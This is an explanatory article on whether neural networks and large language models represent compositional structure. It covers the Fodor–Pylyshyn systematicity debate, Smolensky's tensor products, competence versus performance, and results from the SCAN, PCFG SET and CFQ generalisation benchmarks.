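# Do large language models represent compositionality, and can low test scores understate what they have learned?

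## What do compositionality, competence and performance mean for a neural network?

A language or other system of meaningful signs is compositional if the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Linguists and philosophers use compositionality to explain how people understand sentences they have never encountered. Artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no built-in rules for combining meanings, and critics have argued since 1988 that they lack compositionality. Many networks have failed tests of it. Other researchers reply that the structure exists inside the networks but the tests don't detect it, so the dispute is also about when a poor score shows that an ability is missing.

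### Systematicity and productivity

The standard statement of the principle of compositionality, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), is that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole expression means. In "Book thieves steal", one rule of English joins "book" to "thieves" and another joins the resulting phrase to "steal", so anyone who knows the three words and the two rules can work out what the sentence means. The principle is usually named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, but he never formulated it explicitly. According to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), his student Rudolf Carnap was the first philosopher to do so.

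The principle of compositionality has few testable consequences on its own, because it doesn't specify what the parts are, what counts as a meaning, or which rules combine the parts. Researchers therefore tend to test for two abilities that compositionality is supposed to explain.

Systematicity is the link between related abilities. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. The claim applies only to grammar. People learn vocabulary piece by piece, so knowing "cat" doesn't help them understand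 "deciduous conifer".

The other ability is productivity, the capacity to handle an unlimited number of expressions, of any length, using finite means. A speaker can extend "John loves Mary" to "Tom knows that John loves Mary" and then to "Jane doubts that Tom knows that John loves Mary", and the grammar sets no limit on how far this can go. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the limits people show in practice to memory and attention, since speakers do better with more time or with pencil and paper, neither of which adds to their knowledge of English. Connectionists, who modelled the mind as a neural network, did not accept this idealisation and pointed to how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore relied more on systematicity, which does not require assuming infinite capacities, to argue that the mind is not a connectionist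 network.

Even systematicity has unclear limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone understands "within an hour" and "without a watch", but it is unclear whether they also understand "within a watch". The argument from these abilities to compositionality is also an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation would undermine it. Language models might provide one. They produce and process new sentences, and if they turn out to do so without composing meanings, the same abilities in people are weaker evidence of composition than linguists have supposed.

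### Language models in outline

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain how language models work in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's error on some task, which for a language model is prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "be". To generate text, the model appends a predicted token and runs again on the longer sequence.

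In a transformer, the dominant design, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates the vector with information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that matter more in context. A token's vector at a given layer is called an internal state, a hidden state or an activation. If a model represents who loves whom in "John loves Mary", that information should be somewhere in these vectors.

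A model trained to predict text, often on trillions of words, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

The training objective shapes a network's computations but doesn't specify what they are. A network trained mostly to predict tokens could lower its error by memorising common phrases or by acquiring something like a grammar, and we can't determine which from the objective alone. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a network can do nothing except predict tokens.

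### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated the same problem with an example, retold by Russin and colleagues, of a toy language with ten names, ten predicates and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining a name to a predicate, while another has learned each of the hundred sentences separately. The two behave identically over the whole language. Evans thought an investigator could tell them apart by looking for the structure inside the speaker, or by introducing a new name in a single sentence and testing whether the speaker understands that name with the other nine predicates.

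Nearly everyone in machine learning responded to Fodor and Pylyshyn by testing whether a network's outputs are systematic. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) object that the original claim was about representations, namely that the internal states that stand for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" must share parts. A network might pass the behavioural tests without these shared parts, or have them and still fail.

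Behavioural tests also vary widely in difficulty. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) graded them by how much the test sentences differ from the training sentences, and distinguished weak, quasi- and strong systematicity. Hadley made the criteria for strong systematicity stricter two years later, and the table uses that version. The training sentences in the table are samples from what would be a larger set.

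| Degree | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary"; "Jim loves John"; "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" | Only the combination. Each word has already appeared in the same position |
| Quasi | "Jane saw Tom"; "Mary saw Jane"; "Bob knows that Jane saw Mary" | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" | "Mary" as subject and "Tom" as object of an embedded clause, after filling those roles only in simple sentences |
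| Strong | "woman likes boys"; "girls see man that woman likes" | "boys like girls that man sees" | Male nouns as subjects and female nouns as objects, in the main clause and the embedded one |

Under the 1992 definition, a network could earn the strong grade by handling words in new positions in simple sentences. Phillips gives an example in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, where a network that has seen "John" only as the person loved must work out who does the loving in "John loves Mary". The 1994 definition also requires the network to handle words in new positions inside embedded clauses.

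Hadley held that people reach the strong grade early in life. For example, a child at the zoo hears "look at the otter" and "this is an otter", and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, despite never having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

A network can score high on novel sentences while showing only weak systematicity. The connectionists St. John and McClelland generated all 2,000 sentences of a small language, trained a network on 1,750 and tested it on the other 250. It assigned the right meaning to 97% of them. Hadley pointed out that each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back, which is next to impossible if the choice was random. The 97% was therefore evidence of weak systematicity only, because the network had almost certainly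 seen every word in every position.

Phillips's analysis shows why the strong grade is harder for some designs. Suppose a network has one output unit for "Mary" in first position and a separate one for "Mary" in second position, and training never puts "Mary" second. The second unit is then trained only on cases in which it should stay off, so the network has no examples from which to learn when to switch it on. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it processes words one at a time through the same weights. On the simple task of repeating a pair of items, Phillips's recurrent network was 76% correct on an item in an unseen position after 50 training pairs and 100% correct after 200. Phillips nonetheless concluded that neither design is systematic in general.

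The table's example of strong systematicity is Frank (2006), *Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network*, which tested a different recurrent design with most of its connections left at random values. Ten networks learned to predict the next word from sentences in which female nouns were always subjects and male nouns always objects. Frank then reversed the roles in 1,600 test sentences and compared the predictions with those of a hypothetical network that had learned the training set perfectly but could not generalise at all. Only 0.38% of the individual scores fell below that baseline. The networks were weakest where they had to match a verb to one of two nouns, one singular and one plural. This is good evidence that a network without purpose-built grammatical machinery can be strongly systematic to a degree, at least about which words may follow which, though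 the task did not test meaning.

A weakness of Hadley's scheme is that, as Frank concedes, nobody had properly defined "syntactic position". In "girls that woman likes see boys", for example, "girls" is the subject of "see" but also the object of "likes". Frank stipulated that a noun directly after a verb counts as an object and every other noun as a subject. Large language models pose a worse problem, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training text and so cannot establish that a word is in a new position. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training data the experimenters control.

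### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The terms go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is usually defined in terms of the knowledge that underlies an ability, so applying the definition to a neural network seems to presuppose that the network has such knowledge, which is in dispute.

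Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without requiring beliefs, motives or a human way of doing the task. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their example, a system that looks up answers in a table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, however well it scores on those sums, because it cannot answer any others. A network that has learned a general procedure is competent even if no person adds that way. Evans's two speakers differ in the same respect.

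Inferring competence from performance can therefore go wrong in either direction. A student may pass a test by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. Vegner and colleagues recount some less tidy cases from experimental psychology. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching items and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers once took success as a sign that the animal grasps the relation "same", but later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied a set of items was, with no grasp of the relation. The opposite problem arises in research on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. An infant who fails the test may lack this understanding or may just be distracted, and decades of work have not settled at what age children have it.

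Researchers who study language models usually check whether a good score reflects memorisation or some shortcut, but take a bad score at face value. Millière and Rathkopf consider this asymmetry a bias unless someone can justify it, because networks, too, can fail through an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure that isn't part of the ability being tested.

They have a point, but the definition does not settle which allowances are fair under "ideal conditions". A defender can excuse any failure by making the conditions generous enough, but under very strict conditions people would lack an unbounded command of grammar too, since Fodor and Pylyshyn needed pencil and paper to make the case for it. Anyone who claims hidden competence therefore has to say what conditions would bring the ability out and why those conditions do not supply the answer. Millière and Buckner call performance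 "defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it, and for a neural network many of those facts are about its internal states.

### What makes an internal state a representation

Engineers often use "representation" for almost any pattern of activity inside a network. Philosophers use the word more strictly, and Millière and Buckner reduce their requirements to two main conditions. The information condition requires the pattern to reliably carry information about what it is supposed to represent. The use condition requires later processing to rely on that information, so that changing the pattern would change the output in a way that makes sense given what the pattern is about.

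Their worked example is grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" and ignore the nearer, singular "cabinet". Researchers check the information condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, here singular or plural, from the network's internal states. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the states carry the information, but this does not show that the model uses it. Vegner and colleagues note that probes can recover properties irrelevant to the network's task, even ones that experimenters added to the input at random.

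Researchers test the use condition with causal interventions, in which they change an internal state and observe whether the output changes as predicted. If removing only the information about grammatical number makes verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues, whose experiment Millière and Buckner cite, found that erasing number information impairs agreement.

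Many philosophers add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. This requirement suggests a useful way to study a model's mistakes. Suppose a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe decodes "plural" from its internal state. If shifting that state towards "singular" corrects the verb, the error probably came from a wrong value in a mechanism that otherwise works.

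### What a test result can show

Vegner and colleagues combine these distinctions into three cases, which depend on whether a test is valid. A test is valid if only a system with the ability in question could pass it.

In the first case the test is not valid. A network may score well by memorising or by exploiting regularities in the data, and neither a high score nor a low one is much evidence about its representations. The 97% that Hadley re-examined is an example if someone offers it as evidence of strong systematicity.

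In the second case the test is valid and the network passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues agree that a pass is evidence of such representations if one accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory, but think that proof requires looking inside the network. A network that behaved systematically without such representations would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and show that they were wrong about what systematic behaviour requires.

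The third case, a valid test that the network fails, matters most for judging low scores. The network may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them for the task. Either problem would produce the same score. Vegner and colleagues expect the second to become more common as systems grow more complex. One part of a system may represent the structure of a sentence well, but a later, unsystematic part may spoil the result before it reaches the output.

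An experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, described in the survey, comes close to showing idle structure, which a network represents but does not use. They trained a transformer on a numerical task in which systematic combinations of a few hidden variables generated the data. The network did well on tasks like those in its training, and they could decode the hidden variables from its internal states. It failed on tasks outside that range, even though the variables could be decoded. When they added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input, the combined system generalised.

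On the unfamiliar tasks, the original network met the information condition but not the use condition. It is harder to say whether it also had the competence. Millière and Rathkopf's definition concerns what a system can compute under ideal conditions, and adding the second network did more than change the conditions, because it supplied a component that the original lacked. The second network's success shows that the information was good enough to solve the problem. To credit the original network with the ability, we would want to see it succeed with its own weights when an obstacle is removed and no new component is added.

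## Why did critics say neural networks could not be compositional?

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network can behave systematically, since someone could wire one to work as an ordinary symbol-processing computer, and it would then be as systematic as the program it ran. But they denied that networks could replace symbols as the explanation of why thought is systematic.

### Two machines that draw the same inference

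Their argument starts from two simple machines that both infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The other is a small network in which a node labelled "A and B" is connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second.

On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, so the machine's one rule works for any P and Q, however long they are. In the network, only the label "A and B" contains an "A". The node itself has no parts that mean anything, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. The network would also need another connection to infer C from "C and D".

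Fodor and Pylyshyn call the tape machine Classical, a term they define by two claims. The first is that representations have combinatorial structure, so that complex ones consist of simpler ones and get their meanings from those parts and their arrangement. The second is that processes apply to a representation according to its form. A mind that works this way has a language of thought, a system of internal symbols with its own grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both claims literally, so the parts of a mental symbol have to correspond to physical states of the brain, and those states have to cause the behaviour.

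Many connectionists of the time represented each concept with a large group of units. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made no difference, because a pattern across a thousand units can lack meaningful parts, just as a single node does.

### From systematicity to the dilemma

With the two kinds of machine in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
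2. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents something. Connectionists agree with this.
3. The link between the two thoughts is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
4. The explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both.
5. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. They only cause one another.
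6. The mind, considered as a system of representations, is therefore not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by pointing out that nobody has a mind that consists of the ability to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They extend the claim to animals without language. They argue that if animal minds were unsystematic, it should be common to find animals that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer no experiments and say only that they are "prepared to bet" that such animals are not common.

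For the fourth premise, they say that there don't seem to be any other explanations. This was a fair description of the field in 1988. Russin and colleagues recount that the main earlier rival was behaviourism, which explained behaviour by learned associations between stimulus and response and had trouble accounting for sentences that a speaker had never encountered.

Even if this conclusion is right, neurons might implement a classical system, much as transistors implement a spreadsheet. A description of the network would then describe the hardware of thought but leave the psychology unchanged. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) restates the resulting dilemma. Connectionism is not an adequate theory of cognition if it can't explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

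### Why a systematic network is not enough

Under the third premise, a connectionist cannot refute this argument just by building a network that handles both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote that connectionists had to explain "how systematicity could be necessary", not just show that it was possible. A designer can wire a network so that it can represent "a stands in relation R to b" if and only if it can represent "b stands in relation R to a". But the designer could just as well replace the second condition with something unrelated, such as being able to represent the last of the Mohicans. Nothing about networks as such favours one wiring over the other, so the designer's choice, rather than the architecture, explains the systematicity.

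It isn't clear that classical systems meet this reasonable demand either. To explain why English is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that a rule joins a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A symbol system could instead have a grammar that allows "John" only before the verb and "the girl" only after it. This system would be classical, because it has combinatorial structure and structure-sensitive rules, but it couldn't represent the girl loving John. The guarantee comes from constituents together with a grammar that sorts words into broad categories. A classicist can reply that the restricted grammar is contrived and that no mind would develop it, but a connectionist can then fairly say the same about the network with the Mohicans.

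Hadley also discussed the necessity requirement, and doubted that any connectionist system of the time could meet it if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis was correct.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to show that the fifth premise is false. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way to build structured representations out of patterns of activity.

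A small example shows the problem he had to overcome. Let the vector for John be (1, 2) and the vector for Mary be (3, 1). Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding its word vectors. Leaving out "loves" for now, "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and "Mary loves John" becomes (3, 1) + (1, 2), which is also (4, 3). Including "loves" would add the same vector to both sums, so they would still be equal.

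One solution is to use separate units for John as lover and John as beloved. This distinguishes the sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to it. If the two are primitive features, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". The solution then doesn't explain why anyone who can think with one can also think with the other.

Smolensky's method gives each role its own vector and combines it with the word's vector using the tensor product, written ⊗. This product is a grid of every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other. Here, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The table lists each grid row by row, with semicolons between rows.

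| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the bare words | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Bind the subject | John ⊗ subject = (1, 0; 2, 0) | Mary ⊗ subject = (3, 0; 1, 0) |
| Bind the object | Mary ⊗ object = (0, 3; 0, 1) | John ⊗ object = (0, 1; 0, 2) |
| Add the two bindings | (1, 3; 2, 1) | (3, 1; 1, 2) |
| Multiply by the subject role | (1, 2), which is John | (3, 1), which is Mary |

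The last step is to multiply the numbers in each row of the grid by the matching numbers in the role vector and add the products. For "John loves Mary", using the subject role, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. Using the object role instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

The two sentences now have different representations, and both come from the same vectors for John and Mary. John as subject and John as object are now related features, because each is the John vector multiplied by a role. A network that has the two words, the two roles and the multiplication can represent either sentence. The method also extends to embedded sentences, since the result of one binding can itself be bound to a role. However, each further binding to a two-number role doubles the size of the representation, from a grid of four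 numbers to eight, then sixteen.

With these roles, each word occupies its own column of the grid. Smolensky calls this kind of storage a register. He thought registers were unnatural in a connectionist model, and the method works without them. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (−1, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes (−2, 4; 1, 3). No row or column of this grid is the vector for John or Mary, and every number in it depends on both. Multiplying the grid by the subject role and halving the result still gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for John.

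Smolensky wanted the symbolic description to capture useful structure in the network's activity, while the processing itself still relied on many soft constraints acting in parallel. He did not want a network that merely implemented symbolic rules, which he thought would be faster and more tolerant of faults than other symbolic AI but just as brittle. According to *Classicism, Connectionism, and The Harmonic Mind*, a philosophy blog post about a later meeting, he was surprised that Fodor's side had picked him as "the enemy", since most other connectionists wanted to get rid of symbolic structures altogether.

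Smolensky's construction casts doubt on the fifth premise by showing that a network can hold structured representations. It does not show that networks tend to learn them, because the theorist chooses the roles and builds in the binding. He wrote in the same paper that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough for a network to learn linguistic representations by itself.

### Are the constituents really there?

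Fodor and McLaughlin replied that tensor products lack real constituents. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their definition, under which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is "tokened", meaning that a physical instance of it is produced, whenever the other is. For example, whenever "A and B" is on the tape, an "A" is on the tape too. But when a network is in the state (−2, 4; 1, 3), the pattern (1, 2) isn't anywhere in it. We can calculate the pattern from the grid, but Fodor and McLaughlin held that something absent from a system can't cause anything the system does. They concluded that processing can't be sensitive to John's presence in the sentence, and that a tensor product at best represents a structure it doesn't have.

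A network could extract the constituents, such as John and Mary, and then apply a rule to them, but a network that always did so would be doing something close to what a classical system does. To escape the dilemma, a connectionist needed a network that responds to the structure of a representation without taking it apart.

In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a network he built that learned to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Each of the three positions in a sentence could hold one of five words, which gives 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. An encoding network compressed each sentence into 13 numbers from which it could rebuild the original. A separate network then learned to convert the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its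 passive counterpart, without first recovering the words. Chalmers trained this second network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. It got all 50 right, and conversion from passive to active was equally accurate.

This is a direct counterexample to the claim that processing can't be sensitive to structure unless the constituents are explicitly present. It is weaker evidence that networks generalise. The encoding network was trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the converter. Chalmers also chose the sentences at random, so the converter's training almost certainly included every word in each of its positions. By Hadley's grades, it therefore showed only weak systematicity. Chalmers says the experiment does not model learning, since people can form a passive without first seeing more than half of all possible sentences. But he only needed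 to rule out a look-up table of memorised pairs, which could not have handled the 50 new sentences.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Chalmers also thought the 1988 argument had a flaw that could be shown without an experiment. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network with one node per concept can't have compositional meanings, and then say that spreading each concept over many units changes nothing. If that is right, no network has compositional meanings. But everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that a network implementing a classical computer does have them. Chalmers found nothing in the argument that exempts such networks.

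Chalmers traced the mistake in the critics' argument to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. That assumption is false for a network that implements a computer, because a symbol can be in different places at different times. It is also false for Smolensky's network, in which the pattern for John changes with John's role. Chalmers concluded that the argument works against networks with one fixed node per concept but leaves open whether other networks can be compositional.

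Defenders can read the argument as a claim about any system that lacks classical constituents. It then doesn't apply to networks that implement a classical system, since those have classical constituents. But Chalmers objects that this reading assumes what is in dispute, that only classical constituents can support compositional meanings.

On necessity, he replied that Fodor and McLaughlin had considered the wrong alternatives. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be compositional either, but nobody thinks this makes human compositionality an accident. He thought the question should be whether a system of the right kind would become compositional under any normal course of development. He said that connectionists had identified a property that makes networks compositional but still had to explain why development reliably produces it.

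Large language models are relevant to that missing explanation because their developers don't build in roles or bindings. If training on text reliably produced structured representations across different models and training runs, and not just in a single model, this would begin to answer the demand for necessity.

### Why neither side conceded

The debate produced more models through the 1990s, but hardly anyone changed their mind. *On being systematically connectionist*, published in 1994, lists half a dozen attempts to meet the challenge and reports that no major classicist had conceded in print that any of them succeeded. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that Smolensky's solution failed. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended it as an account of systematicity that does not implement a classical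 system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the proposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky and Chalmers, do not refute their conclusion.

Part of the disagreement was about what "classical" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two claims, and Aydede noticed that neither covers how the parts are physically stored. A network therefore meets the definition if it has combinatorial representations and its processing is sensitive to their structure. Aydede concluded that such a network has a new and interesting kind of language of thought, whatever its designers call it. He left open whether any existing network qualified. He also observed that Fodor and McLaughlin had never properly argued that only explicit constituents can have effects, and seemed to regard it as obvious.

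Aydede's reading seems better, since it follows the definition that started the debate. But it makes the dilemma much less threatening to connectionists. If every network with structured representations counts as an implementation, saying that a successful network "merely" implements a language of thought tells us little about how it works or how it came to work that way.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

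The language of thought still has defenders, including Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2023). The evidence they should accept from a language model depends on which definition they adopt. Under Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, researchers would have to find a physical instance of each constituent inside the representation of the whole and show that it affects what the model does. Under Aydede's, they would only have to show by causal intervention that the model's processing follows the structure, in whatever format. Millière and Buckner describe binding mechanisms in trained transformers that look like steps in this direction, but they consider it unsettled whether these amount to a classical architecture. A positive finding would not necessarily count against the language of thought, because under Aydede's definition its defenders could claim the model as an example.

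Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, considers the choice between the two approaches a false one and calls the extreme positions on both sides "sterile". On this view, language models combine both approaches in how they represent and process language. The view predicts that researchers looking inside the models will find some grammatical information in a nearly discrete form, like a symbol, and other information that is graded and spread out. Finding only one of the two would count against the view. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) similarly argues that language models and generative theories of grammar are more compatible than they appear.

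In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) challenge the fourth premise. Some of the best evidence for symbols in the human mind has been that people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern neural networks have similar abilities, so these abilities no longer show that human thought is symbolic. They still think symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve, and they note that networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced. They also think the case for symbols in the mind would regain some strength if people could do something that networks with comparable training could not.

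Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can prove. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. It learned to follow new instructions about as accurately as people and made some of the same mistakes. Critics answered that it failed on trivial variations. Millière and Buckner think the disagreement depends on whether the goal is to model the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system or the performance of actual people, who are sometimes unsystematic.

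Classicists who attribute people's lapses to limits on memory and attention would need a reason not to explain networks' errors in a similar way. One possible reason is that we have independent evidence of what limits human memory.

Other sceptics think the networks still fail too badly for any of this to matter. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a philosopher's commentary posted in 2025, argues that recent progress has not substantially weakened the old objections. Its evidence includes tests of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP scored above 92% on single descriptions such as "red cube", but only 31% on new combinations of two described objects. It scored zero on new cases where word order matters, such as "cube behind cylinder". A system that merely added up its words would also fail these cases, because the sum is the same in either order.

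CLIP's internal states were also evidence against compositionality. If CLIP represented spatial relations compositionally, then starting from "mug on table", subtracting "mug under table" and adding "bowl under table" should give something close to "bowl on table", but it rarely did.

These are real failures of composition, but the commentary's detailed evidence is all about images, and most of it comes from models that were already old by 2025. It is weak evidence about how current language models handle sentences. The commentary's other requirement is harder to meet. To explain human imagination, a network would have to succeed after training that resembles human experience, but language models learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

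## What did tests of compositional generalisation find?

By 2017 recurrent networks were the best systems for machine translation, and researchers began to test them for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The experimenter typically writes a small grammar, generates sentences from it, and divides them so that the training set contains every word and rule but leaves out certain combinations. The network then has to interpret the missing combinations. As a control, the experimenter also divides the same sentences at random. If a network does well on the random division but badly on the other, it has apparently learned the training material without learning the rules that generated it.

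### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, in which a network translates simplified English commands into sequences of actions. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting and "thrice" applies only to "walk". They tried 180 versions of a recurrent network and divided the commands in three ways.

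When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% still gave about 93% accuracy. Vegner and colleagues suspect that a random split requires only weak systematicity, because most test commands join two halves that the network has already seen in other commands.

The second division was by length. Training included every command that needed up to 22 actions, and the test commands needed between 24 and 48. The best network scored 20.8%, partly because it stopped too early, which is an auxiliary factor. When Lake and Baroni made it continue to the correct length, its score rose to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell from 96% on the shortest outputs to 23% on the longest.

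In the third division, the network was trained on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. It was then tested on commands like "jump twice", and the best score was 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%. The difference is that the action LTURN also occurs in the output of other commands, such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, while JUMP appeared only in the output of "jump".

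In the "turn left" test, one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". A person who had learned the rules would be unlikely to make that mistake, so even a score of 90% was not good evidence that the network had learned them.

Lake and Baroni also measured the cosine similarity between the network's internal vectors for different commands. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look", but the closest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. This internal evidence is consistent with the low score. The network seems not to have represented jumping as the same kind of thing as running, which would explain why it failed to apply "twice" to "jump".

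Lake and Baroni concede that seeing "jump" only by itself may give a network too little evidence that jumping combines like walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. It could learn to combine "jump", but it needed many examples, whereas a network using a rule should need one or none. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN doesn't always measure the generalisation it was designed to measure.

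### PCFG SET

In SCAN, a command can join only two short phrases. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCFG SET, which allows much deeper nesting. Its inputs are functions applied to strings of letters, and one input can contain dozens of functions. The function "echo" repeats the last letter of a string and "repeat" writes the whole string twice, so "repeat echo A B" gives A B B A B B.

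Hupkes and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network (a design that combines neighbouring words first) and a transformer. The transformer did best, with 92% on ordinary test items. Its score fell to 72% when the test contained pairs of functions that had never occurred next to each other in training. It scored 50% when the training examples had at most eight functions and the test examples had at least nine.

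The drop from 92% to 72% surprised the experimenters, who had designed the task so that a high score would already require recombining functions. Training may have included fewer examples of the functions in the withheld pairs, or the transformer may have learned frequent pairs as single units, as a person might learn "once upon a time" as one phrase. Learning pairs this way works as long as training covers every pair. A further test supports the second explanation. It checked whether the transformer built up its answers from the smallest parts, and the transformer was consistent only 54% of the time.

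A network that uses larger units still combines parts, though not the parts the experimenter had in mind, so the 72% is not a simple measure of how compositional the transformer was. Hupkes and colleagues think that using larger units can be sensible, but that a network should also keep the individual functions available for when they occur separately.

### Compound divergence

For SCAN and PCFG SET, the experimenters picked by hand which combinations to withhold. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a general measure of how new the combinations in a test are. They wrote rules that generate questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query that finds the answer. The resulting data set, CFQ, has 239,357 questions.

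They call individual rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test question "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" combines familiar atoms into a new compound. In their view, a good test has almost the same mix of atoms as the training set but a very different mix of compounds.

To measure the difference, let p be a compound's share of all the compounds in the training set and q its share in the test set. Compound divergence is

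1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9,

where the sum is over all compounds. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no compound in common. The small exponent on p makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does. For example, suppose there are only two compounds, and they make up 10% and 90% of the test set. If they make up 90% and 10% of the training set, the divergence is only about 0.15. If the second compound is missing from training altogether, the divergence is about 0.87.

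A search program split the questions into training and test sets to make compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atoms nearly the same in both. Three architectures, two of them transformers, scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on random splits. On the maximum-divergence splits they scored between 14.9% and 18.9%, despite having about 96,000 training examples. Scores on splits with intermediate divergence fell in between. Compound divergence explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22%.

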